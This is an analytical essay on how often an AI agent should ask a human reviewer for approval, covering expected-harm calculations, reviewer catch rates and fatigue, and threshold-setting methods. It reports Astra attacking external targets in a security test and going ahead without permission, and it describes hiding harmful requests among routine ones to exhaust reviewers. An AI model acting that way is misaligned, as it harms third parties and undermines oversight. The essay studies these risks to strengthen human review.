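A developer can estimate the loss as a range and check whether the decision changes within it. If a severe loss could be anywhere from $20,000 to $2 million, the expected harm from never asking is between $21.30 and $1,011.30 per task. Asking with 95% recall reduces that to between $1.07 and $50.57. This saves at least $20 per task and costs $1.18 in questions, so it is better than never asking anywhere in that range.

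Whether the agent should always ask is less clear. With a perfect reviewer, always asking costs $20 per task and becomes the better policy only if a severe loss exceeds about $730,000. The developer only has to judge whether a severe loss would be above or below that figure. Some comparisons depend even less on the exact size of the loss. Version B of the office agent, which misses four severe cases, is worse than version C, which misses 100 minor ones, whenever a severe loss is above $270.

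A developer can also report how often harm reaches *each severity level or higher*, which requires no prices. If the office agent never asks, it causes harm of at least minor severity 0.1 times per task, at least serious harm 0.01 times and severe harm 0.0005 times. To recover the expected harm, we multiply each rate by the extra loss at that level compared with the level below:

0.1 × $20 + 0.01 × $980 + 0.0005 × $199,000 = $111.30.

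If one agent has a lower rate than another at every severity level, it has lower expected harm for any set of losses that rises with severity. Anthropic's statement that the gap held at every level it tested is therefore more informative than the level 7 figures alone, although the statement applies only to the flagged sessions.

When one agent does better at low severity levels and worse at high ones, the choice between them does depend on the losses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a possible example from tests of agents against malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A defence that marks untrusted text reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini, an older model, from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs that reached the top two of seven severity levels rose from one to three. Such a small increase could easily be chance, but even a real one would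 not show up in an overall success rate.

The study also shows a weakness of using models to grade severity. Three recent models graded 188 runs and agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.91 out of 1. Yet all three rated every case in the most severe category two levels too low. That category covered chains of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending out a file and then deleting it, and the graders recognised only the first step. High overall agreement mostly reflects the common cases, so a developer should check a grader separately on the most severe ones.

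### The average of the worst tasks

Even if the loss figures are accurate, the average can be the same for many small losses as for one ruinous loss. If agent D loses $200 in one task in 10 and agent E loses $200,000 in one task in 10,000, both lose an average of $20 per task.

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per task | $20 | $20 |
| Loss that 99% of tasks do not exceed | $200 | $0 |
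| Average loss in the worst 1% of tasks | $200 | $2,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.01% of tasks | $200 | $200,000 |

A large company that runs millions of tasks may be indifferent between the two agents, but a small firm that couldn't survive losing $200,000 should prefer D. The average loss in the worst 1% of tasks, which finance calls expected shortfall, shows this difference. A percentile can be misleading, because E looks harmless in 99% of its tasks.

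If the office agent never asks and each harmful action falls in a different task, the worst 100 of 10,000 tasks contain the five severe and 95 serious losses and average $10,950 in harm, about 98 times the overall expected harm. This average depends on the invented $200,000 even more than the overall one does, so it also needs a range. A developer should choose in advance what percentage of tasks to count as the worst, because the comparison between D and E changes greatly between 1% and 0.01%.

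### Harm to other people

Whoever sets an agent's threshold often doesn't bear all the losses. Suppose the office agent is about to email a file with 500 customers' details and may have the wrong address. If it does, handling the complaint would cost the company $1,000, while the customers would lose $100 each, or $50,000 in total. The agent should ask when the risk is above 0.2% if the company counts only its own loss, but above about 0.004% if it counts everyone's. The company pays for the questions but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it has an incentive to let the agent ask too rarely.

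Published measures can share this bias. OpenAI defines level 3 by what a reasonable user would object to, and Anthropic's measure of unintended harm excludes anything the user explicitly requested. Both are sensible ways to judge whether an agent follows its user's wishes, but they may miss damage to outsiders that the user accepts. A developer can add a separate line to the expected-harm calculation for losses to people outside the organisation, even if the only estimate is a wide range.

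OpenAI reports a UK AI Security Institute test of Astra that involved harm of this kind. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be available. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra often asked for permission first (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). The institute notes that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it may behave differently on real systems.

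## How the human reviewer changes the calculation

A question prevents harm only if the person who reads it stops the action. The share of harmful actions that an agent and its reviewer stop together is therefore

system recall = agent's recall × reviewer's catch rate.

The office agent asks about 95% of the actions its user would stop. If the user catches half of the harmful actions they see, system recall is 47.5%. If the user catches one in ten, it is 9.5%. At that catch rate, a better agent would hardly help, because raising its recall from 95% to 100% would stop another 0.5% of harmful actions, while doubling the user's catch rate to 20% would stop another 9.5%.

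### A test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic measured a catch rate directly in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text was different. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

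The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A catch rate measured on one set of actions may therefore overstate the rate for another, especially if the second set contains the cases that are hard for an automatic check.

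Developers protecting their own systems would probably do better than these figures suggest. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and less idea of which files mattered. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but probably not by enough to offset these differences.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the average. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in that group.

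Anthropic was also making the case for turning auto mode on by default in the announcement where it published the study. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but the company chose the commands and the comparison, and didn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked. Still, even if developers on their own machines caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve most of them.

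### Is a 97% approval rate too high?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show how well a user catches errors. If the office agent asked about every action, a user who caught every error would approve 99% of the actions, and a user who caught 13.6% of the errors would approve 99.9%.

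Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do read and push back when they can judge the question, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Some users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 80 in which users had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Their catch rate is zero for the actions they no longer see, and a study that counts only answered prompts would leave those actions out.

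### When more questions stop less harm

Whether the office agent should ask about every action depends on the user's catch rate.

| Policy | Catch rate | Expected harm per task | Cost of questions per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | – | $111.30 | $0 | $111.30 |
| Always ask | 100% | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Always ask | 13.6% | $96.16 | $20.00 | $116.16 |

Asking about everything is worse than never asking if the user catches harmful actions at the testers' average rate. It is better only if the user catches more than 18% of them, which is slightly above the testers' rate early in a session.

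Most of the $20 goes on harmless actions, so a more selective agent should do better. Suppose one version of the agent asks rarely and another constantly, and both judge risk equally well (a *d*′ of 3.29, as before). The next table uses assumed recalls and the testers' early and late catch rates.

| | Asks rarely | Asks constantly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's recall | 80% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.7% | 17% |
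| Questions per 100 tasks | 15 | 176 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 17% | 5% |
| System recall | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Expected harm per task | $96.16 | $105.79 |
| Cost of questions per task | $0.30 | $3.51 |

The agent that rarely asks misses 20 times as many harmful actions as the agent that asks more often, but it and its human reviewer together stop almost three times as many.

The constant asker's system recall depends on how many questions the user answers in one sitting. If the user supervises 25 tasks and then takes a proper break, the constant asker asks them only 44 questions. Their catch rate might then stay at 17%, giving the constant asker a system recall of 16.8%, compared with 13.6% for the other agent, but the harm it prevents is worth only about 40 cents per task more than the extra questions cost. If the user supervises 100 tasks in a sitting, and their catch rate is 17% for the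 first 50 questions and 5% after that, the constant asker's system recall drops to 8.3%.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan builds this kind of fatigue into a simulation. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ questions is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* questions, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further question lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore perfect for the first 25 questions, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and catches a fifth from the 65th onwards.

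Turan applied this to the 125 hard coding-agent actions, each scored for risk by rules or a language model. As the threshold for asking falls, the agent takes fewer dangerous actions without asking, but the reviewer tires from the extra questions and approves more of the dangerous actions they see.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent always asks |
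|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 questions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 questions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about everything is less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions. The safest share is this high because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or should never have run. In ordinary work, where perhaps one action in 100 is harmful, far fewer actions would be worth asking about.

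Extra questions to a tiring reviewer reduce safety only when the agent can rank actions by risk well enough that those it doesn't ask about are mostly harmless. If its risk scores were useless, harmful actions would be equally common among those it asked about and those it didn't. Each extra question would still have at least a 20% chance of stopping the action if it was harmful, and asking about everything would let the least harm through.

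Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people, and suggests a human study to measure the curve. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence that reviewers catch less as they tire. But they caught only 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, while Turan assumes a fresh reviewer catches all of them. If the testers are typical, reducing fatigue can prevent only a small share of reviewers' misses.

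A limited capacity also creates a security risk, since an attacker can bury a harmful request among many routine ones.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The tester study shows that people approve dangerous commands but not why. Psychologists have studied several possible causes in other kinds of monitoring, including the vigilance decrement, a loss of attention during long periods of watching, and the cry-wolf effect, or alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence for both. Testers who had answered 50 prompts had spent longer on the task and seen more harmless prompts, so either effect could have contributed.

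Rarity itself also causes misses. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Later studies found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

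If people read prompts in a similar way, needless questions do harm even when the user isn't tired. An office agent that always asks shows its user one harmful action in every 100 questions. An agent that asks selectively, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% recall, shows 16 in every 100. The higher share should make harmful actions easier to catch, although finding a shape among other shapes is a very different task from working out what a command does.

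Making people search more carefully has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was showing short bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms.

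Later attempts had mixed results. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at did not help, nor did splitting the image in half. Having two people search reduced the effect in some studies but not in others. Adding a compulsory delay or a second approver may therefore not fix permission prompts.

The most promising recent result comes from planted targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in a block or scattered throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students weren't simply saying "yes" more often.

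In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on its share of the planted targets. Planted deletions might therefore make a user more alert to deletions without helping them notice a payment to the wrong account. In a more realistic setting, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people screen each image.

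Other studies suggest that motivation and attention matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An employee paid per completed task, however, has an incentive to read less carefully, because careful reading slows them down.

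### Seven months of code review

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two at most, but people may supervise agents for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

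In the same projects, approval rates for code written by people fell over the period, and the size of the agents' submissions stayed about the same. The researchers think reviewers probably became less careful. They think this partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

But they had no measure of code quality. If agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, which re-analysed the same reviews, confirmed the rise in approvals but found that the comments, though fewer, were no less varied, specific or actionable. This weakens the case that reviewers had become careless. It also means that a company can't rely on the wording of comments to detect that reviewers are losing interest.

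### Fewer questions

Developers can remove many prompts without reducing protection if they confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Fewer prompts take up less of users' attention, but the figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining ones more carefully.

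*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a partial test. It had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance and reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten for the person to decide.

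The first group stopped 59.6% of the unwanted actions, and the second stopped 53.9%. The difference could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that fewer questions helped. Eighteen short questions are probably too few to tire anyone, so fewer questions might still help someone who would otherwise answer hundreds.

A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group separately after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, the results show that people can feel in control, as all three groups reported, while approving many actions they never requested.

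### Reviewing plans

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, as the coding agent Devin does. This replaces many prompts with one, and the high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that users take the plans seriously.

A rejection rate doesn't measure how many harmful plans users catch, however. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A plan also can't reveal mistakes that the agent has yet to make. A user could reasonably approve "Pay this month's invoices" without knowing that the agent will copy the wrong account number from the ninth invoice. Plan review is best suited to catching misunderstandings of the goal, so irreversible steps still need their own check.

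### Better explanations

Many prompts give the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts uninformative prompts as a contributing factor in 31 of its 290 reports. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information helps the reviewer. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier.

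Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
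| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

As people got more information, they blocked slightly more harmless requests but also became better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones. Their *d*′ rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the statement of consequences. Most of the gain came from the additional facts. The advantage of the statement of consequences over the full log could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more.

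The extra reading time is easy to justify when the stakes are high. Suppose the better display raises the cost of a question from $2 to $4. For a transfer with a 1% chance of losing $200,000, the expected cost of asking falls from $1,102 to $487. For an action with an expected loss below about $6.50, the short description is cheaper.

Giving reviewers more detail doesn't always help them judge an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

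People catch errors much more easily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed faults that passed those checks and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic tests that couldn't have revealed the problem. This suggests that the office agent should compare account numbers automatically and show any mismatch in its question, so the user doesn't have to remember to check.

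The catch rates in these experiments are several times higher than the testers' 13.6%, but harmful requests were also far more common.

| Study and condition | Share of questions that were harmful or unwanted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Yan, after a model's screening | 70% | 53.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
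| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | 50% | 75.8% |

The studies also differ in their participants and in the kind of harm, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. But a developer shouldn't expect a 76% catch rate from a better prompt when only one question in 100 concerns a harmful action.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. Anthropic's study shows how to do this safely for permission prompts, by changing the displayed text and never running the command. Planted errors that resemble the agent's real mistakes might also keep reviewers more alert, if the results for visual search carry over. To estimate a catch rate of about 14% to within five percentage points, the organisation would need roughly 185 planted errors, spread thinly enough that reviewers don't learn to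 expect them.

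## Choosing an operating point

With 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on every kind of action, the office agent costs $6.75 per task, of which $5.57 is from harm and $1.18 is from questions. About $5 of the harm comes from the small chance of missing a severe action. A developer can reduce the total by choosing a separate operating point (a combination of recall and false-alarm rate) for each level of stakes.

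Suppose the developer can tell from an action's type how much harm it could do. Between a calendar invitation and a large transfer, for example, only the transfer could lose $200,000. Of the 99,000 harmless actions, 90,000 are low-stakes, 8,500 are of types that could cause a serious loss, and 500 are of types that could cause a severe one. The developer lets the agent take all low-stakes actions alone, makes it ask about every severe-type action, and uses risk scores to decide which serious-type actions it must ask about.

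| Type of action | Harmful | Harmless | Setting | Questions | Harm that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes | 900 | 90,000 | Never ask | 0 | $18,000 |
| Serious | 95 | 8,500 | About 95% recall, 10% false alarms | 940 | $5,000 |
| Severe | 5 | 500 | Always ask | 505 | $0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | | 1,445 | $23,000 |

The questions add $2,890, which brings the total to $25,890, or $2.59 per task. The user answers a quarter as many questions and loses far less. Yet precision drops from 16% to 7%, and overall recall drops from 95% to 9.5% because the agent never asks about the 900 minor errors. A developer who compared the two policies by precision or recall alone would pick the more expensive one.

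The result depends on knowing the stakes in advance. If more than about 4% of the severe losses came from actions that looked low-stakes, such as sending an email that turned out to contain a password, the single setting would be cheaper than the tiered policy. The example also assumes a perfect reviewer. If the user caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the tiered policy would save much less, costing $96.77 per task compared with $98.10 for the single setting.

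### Minimise expected cost

A developer who trusts the loss figures and the estimated burden of a question can use them to choose each tier's operating point. If the agent's probabilities are calibrated, the developer can use the cost formula. If there are enough labelled actions to draw an ROC curve, the developer can use an equal-cost line.

By this standard, the tiered policy is still not the cheapest. If the agent's *d*′ of 3.29 holds for low-stakes actions, the best setting for them has a recall of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. This setting adds 1,523 questions and lowers the total cost to $1.42 per task.

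But these extra questions would double the user's workload, and the calculation assumes that the user reads all of them perfectly. If the catch rate fell by just over one percentage point, the extra severe losses would cancel the saving. Minimising expected cost can therefore lead to a bad setting when the developer leaves out factors such as reviewer fatigue. When in doubt, the developer should probably let the agent handle invitations by itself.

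### Cap the miss rate on severe actions

Some losses, such as a leak of medical records, are hard to put a number on. A developer can instead choose the highest acceptable miss rate for severe actions and then minimise false alarms within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. It works without a numerical value for each loss, and as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* points out, it treats the base rate as unknown. The developer does need a sample of severe actions that were not used to train the risk model.

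If the threshold is lowered only until the agent misses no more than 5% of the sample, there is about an even chance that its true miss rate is above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this procedure on 1,000 datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below the 5% limit.

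Their remedy is to leave a margin. Suppose the developer sorts *n* severe actions by risk score and sets the threshold so that the agent misses the *m* lowest-scoring ones. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds the cap α is then at most

Σ C(*n*, *j*) αʲ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *m*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* actions from *n*. The developer picks the largest *m* that keeps this probability below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. With 200 severe actions and a cap of 5%, the obvious procedure allows ten misses, while this one allows four. With fewer than 59 actions, even a threshold with no misses is not enough to establish a 5% cap, for the same reason that a short test without errors proves little.

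A cap on the miss rate also implies a dollar value for a serious loss, even if the developer never chose one. For the office agent's serious-type actions, a 5% miss rate at a 10% false-alarm rate would be the cheapest setting if a serious loss were about $300 (assuming bell-shaped risk scores). The example puts that loss at $1,000, so the 5% cap is too loose. Developers can use this conversion to check a cap that they may otherwise choose because it is a round number.

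Capping missed dangerous actions does not limit false alarms. On Turan's 125 hard coding-agent actions, catching every dangerous one required a false-alarm rate of roughly 100%. With a strict cap and a weak risk model, the agent can end up asking about every action.

### Spend a fixed budget of questions

A developer can also start with the number of questions a user will read properly. Given a ranking of actions by the harm a question would prevent, the agent asks about the highest-ranked actions until it reaches that number.

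For the office agent, asking about a severe-type action prevents $1,980 of harm on average. Asking about a serious-type action that the risk model has flagged prevents about $96, and asking about a flagged low-stakes action prevents about $10. The first 505 questions in a budget should therefore go to severe-type actions and the next 940 to flagged serious ones, which gives the tiered policy above. Halving every loss would not change this ranking, so the developer needs only relative losses to determine it.

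A daily budget of questions is hard to apply because actions arrive one at a time. An agent that has used up Monday's questions by noon can't ask about a large transfer at three o'clock. The developer has to reserve questions for types of action where a mistake would be severe, or let the agent exceed the budget for them. A fixed budget also stays the same on unusually dangerous days.

Saving questions for important actions delays an attack that relies on tiring the reviewer, but doesn't defeat it. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a harmful request among harmless ones, with a reviewer who tires after 25 questions. When the agent asked about 88% of routine actions, the harmful request got past the reviewer 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the agent asked about 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had sent roughly 100 harmless requests. By 250, about 80% of attacks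 succeeded in both cases.

### Set the threshold on held-out cases

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, gives a guarantee about the average loss without requiring accurate probabilities. The developer needs a target α, a risk model, and *n* labelled cases that played no part in training it. For each possible threshold, the developer adds up the losses on these cases, then chooses the least cautious threshold for which

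(total loss + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest possible loss from a single case.

The extra *B* stands for the loss on the next, unseen case. That loss isn't known yet, so the formula uses the largest possible value. The method assumes that the held-out cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is the average of their losses.

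Suppose the office agent's developer wants at most 0.1% of all actions to be harmful ones taken without asking. Each such action counts as a loss of 1. With 9,999 held-out actions, the developer can raise the threshold until nine harmful ones go through, since (9 + 1)/10,000 is 0.1%. The sample should contain about 100 harmful actions, so recall would be about 91%. A target of 1% would be nearly useless, because only 1% of the agent's actions are harmful.

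Conformal risk control's guarantee covers the average over many possible samples, not the particular sample a developer has. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual thresholds missed more than 10%. Because its guarantee covers only the average, the method can certify a 5% miss rate with 19 severe actions, while the stricter Neyman-Pearson procedure needs 59. With 19, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%.

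Losses in dollars require far more data. If a single action can lose $200,000, the term *B*/(*n* + 1) is about $2 per action even with 100,000 held-out actions and no losses. For the office agent, that is $20 per task, as much as it costs to ask about everything. The method works better with a capped loss or a count of errors.

Conformal risk control also assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. This assumption fails if extra questions tire the reviewer and lead them to approve more harmful actions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the loss can then come close to its maximum, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each case's loss at a given threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, provided that the most cautious setting meets the target in every case. Even asking every time would fail that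 condition if the reviewer approves most harmful actions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts the average loss curve instead of each case's. This is less conservative, but it gives a guarantee only as the sample grows without limit.

The usefulness of a guarantee also depends on the quantity it covers. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often unclear how such guarantees relate to people's actual goals. For example, a bound on the number of misses doesn't distinguish wrong invitations from wrong transfers.

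### From robots to phone agents

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied a closely related method, conformal prediction, to robots. A person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model proposes several next steps and scores them, and the robot discards those that score below a cut-off set using about 400 labelled examples. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

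In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help on 58% of the steps. Without help, it completed 38%. The method also met its target in tests with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of their content, but the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%. With a poor model, the robot asks more questions, but the guarantee still holds as long as the person always answers correctly. A later system, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), penalises its model during calibration for leaving out any suitable option. This makes the robot more likely to ask about all the plausible choices than to guess what the user meant.

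*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed message, and a calibrated threshold determines whether the agent carries it out. A second model reviews the rejected actions and decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or stop. *CORA* says a 1% risk budget ensures that at most 1% of the actions taken autonomously are harmful, but its formula bounds the share of *all proposed* actions that are harmful and taken. If the agent takes only half of its proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

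On 150 harmful tasks, the system raised the share handled correctly from 44% to 80%, although its harm rate was slightly higher than the phone agent's alone (4.4% vs. 3.6%). Its rate of needless interventions was 19.2% on these tasks and 0.4% on 150 ordinary ones. On a separate benchmark, it flagged 76% of unsafe cases, up from 44%, but the false alarm rate rose from 26% to 54%. Since *d*′ rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6, most of the higher recall came from flagging more cases. Calibration can put the threshold in the right place, but it can't make the scores better at separating safe cases from unsafe ones.

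An overall risk budget can also hide severe misses, just as overall recall can. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that change one detail of an agent's tool call, such as the recipient of an email. Recipients, accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of all details, so a 1% budget for all details could allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. In one test with a 10% budget, only 2.9% of all details were wrong, but every attack on a target got through.

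Rahman and colleagues therefore give each kind of detail its own budget. In a replay of recorded sessions with six models, this reduced successful attacks from 39.7% to zero. But the share of completed tasks fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it restored the suspicious details to trusted values. Login credentials were too rare for their own budget, because no sample contained more than 22 and certifying a 1% budget takes at least 99. The researchers pooled credentials with other high-risk details, so the guarantee covers the group and not credentials alone. The office agent's five severe actions would also be too few for their own budget, which is a good reason to ask before any action of a severe type.

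### When the costs are uncertain

A cost curve lets a developer compare settings without committing to one set of costs. Drummond and Holte (2000), in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, showed that each point on an ROC plot becomes a straight line on a plot of expected cost. The horizontal axis combines the base rate π with the two error costs:

*x* = π × miss cost / [π × miss cost + (1 − π) × false-alarm cost].

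The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost. Each setting's line runs from its false-alarm rate at the left edge, where only false alarms matter, to its miss rate at the right edge, where only misses matter. The setting with the lowest line at any *x* has the lowest expected cost there.

For Claude Code's auto mode, the full pipeline's line runs from 0.4% to 17%, and the first stage's from 8.5% to 6.6%. The lines cross at *x* = 0.44. A developer who is confident that *x* is below 0.44 can choose the full pipeline without knowing the base rate or the costs exactly. According to *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2006), such plots can also show confidence intervals and whether the difference between two classifiers is statistically significant. Confidence intervals matter for the right end of the full pipeline's line because it is based on only 52 cases.

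Decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, express the comparison in terms of the threshold probability *t* at which a user would just want to be asked. For a set of *N* actions, they plot

net benefit = correct questions/*N* − (false alarms/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Never asking has a net benefit of zero. For the office agent's low-stakes actions, a threshold *t* of 10% means nine false alarms cancel the benefit of one correct question. At 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent asks 855 correct questions and raises 4,500 false alarms, which is better than never asking. If the user finds questions twice as annoying, *t* rises to 20% and four false alarms cancel one correct question. This setting is then worse than never asking, but the more selective one, with 82% recall and a 0.9% false-alarm rate, still has a positive net benefit.

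To find the threshold *t*, a developer can ask users how many needless questions they would answer to prevent one mistake. Suppose an office manager would answer five to prevent a wrong invitation, but not twenty. The developer can try numbers in between until the manager has no preference between answering the questions and accepting the mistake. If that happens at ten, *t* for invitations is one in ten.

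Nobody can sensibly say whether they would answer 100,000 questions to avoid one wrong transfer, so the manager has to compare severe losses in smaller steps. The manager might consider a wrong invitation as bad as 10 questions, a serious error as bad as 50 wrong invitations, and a severe error as bad as 200 serious ones. A severe error is then as bad as 10 × 50 × 200 = 100,000 questions. Inaccuracies multiply too, so if each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of two, the result could be anywhere from 12,500 to 800,000 questions.

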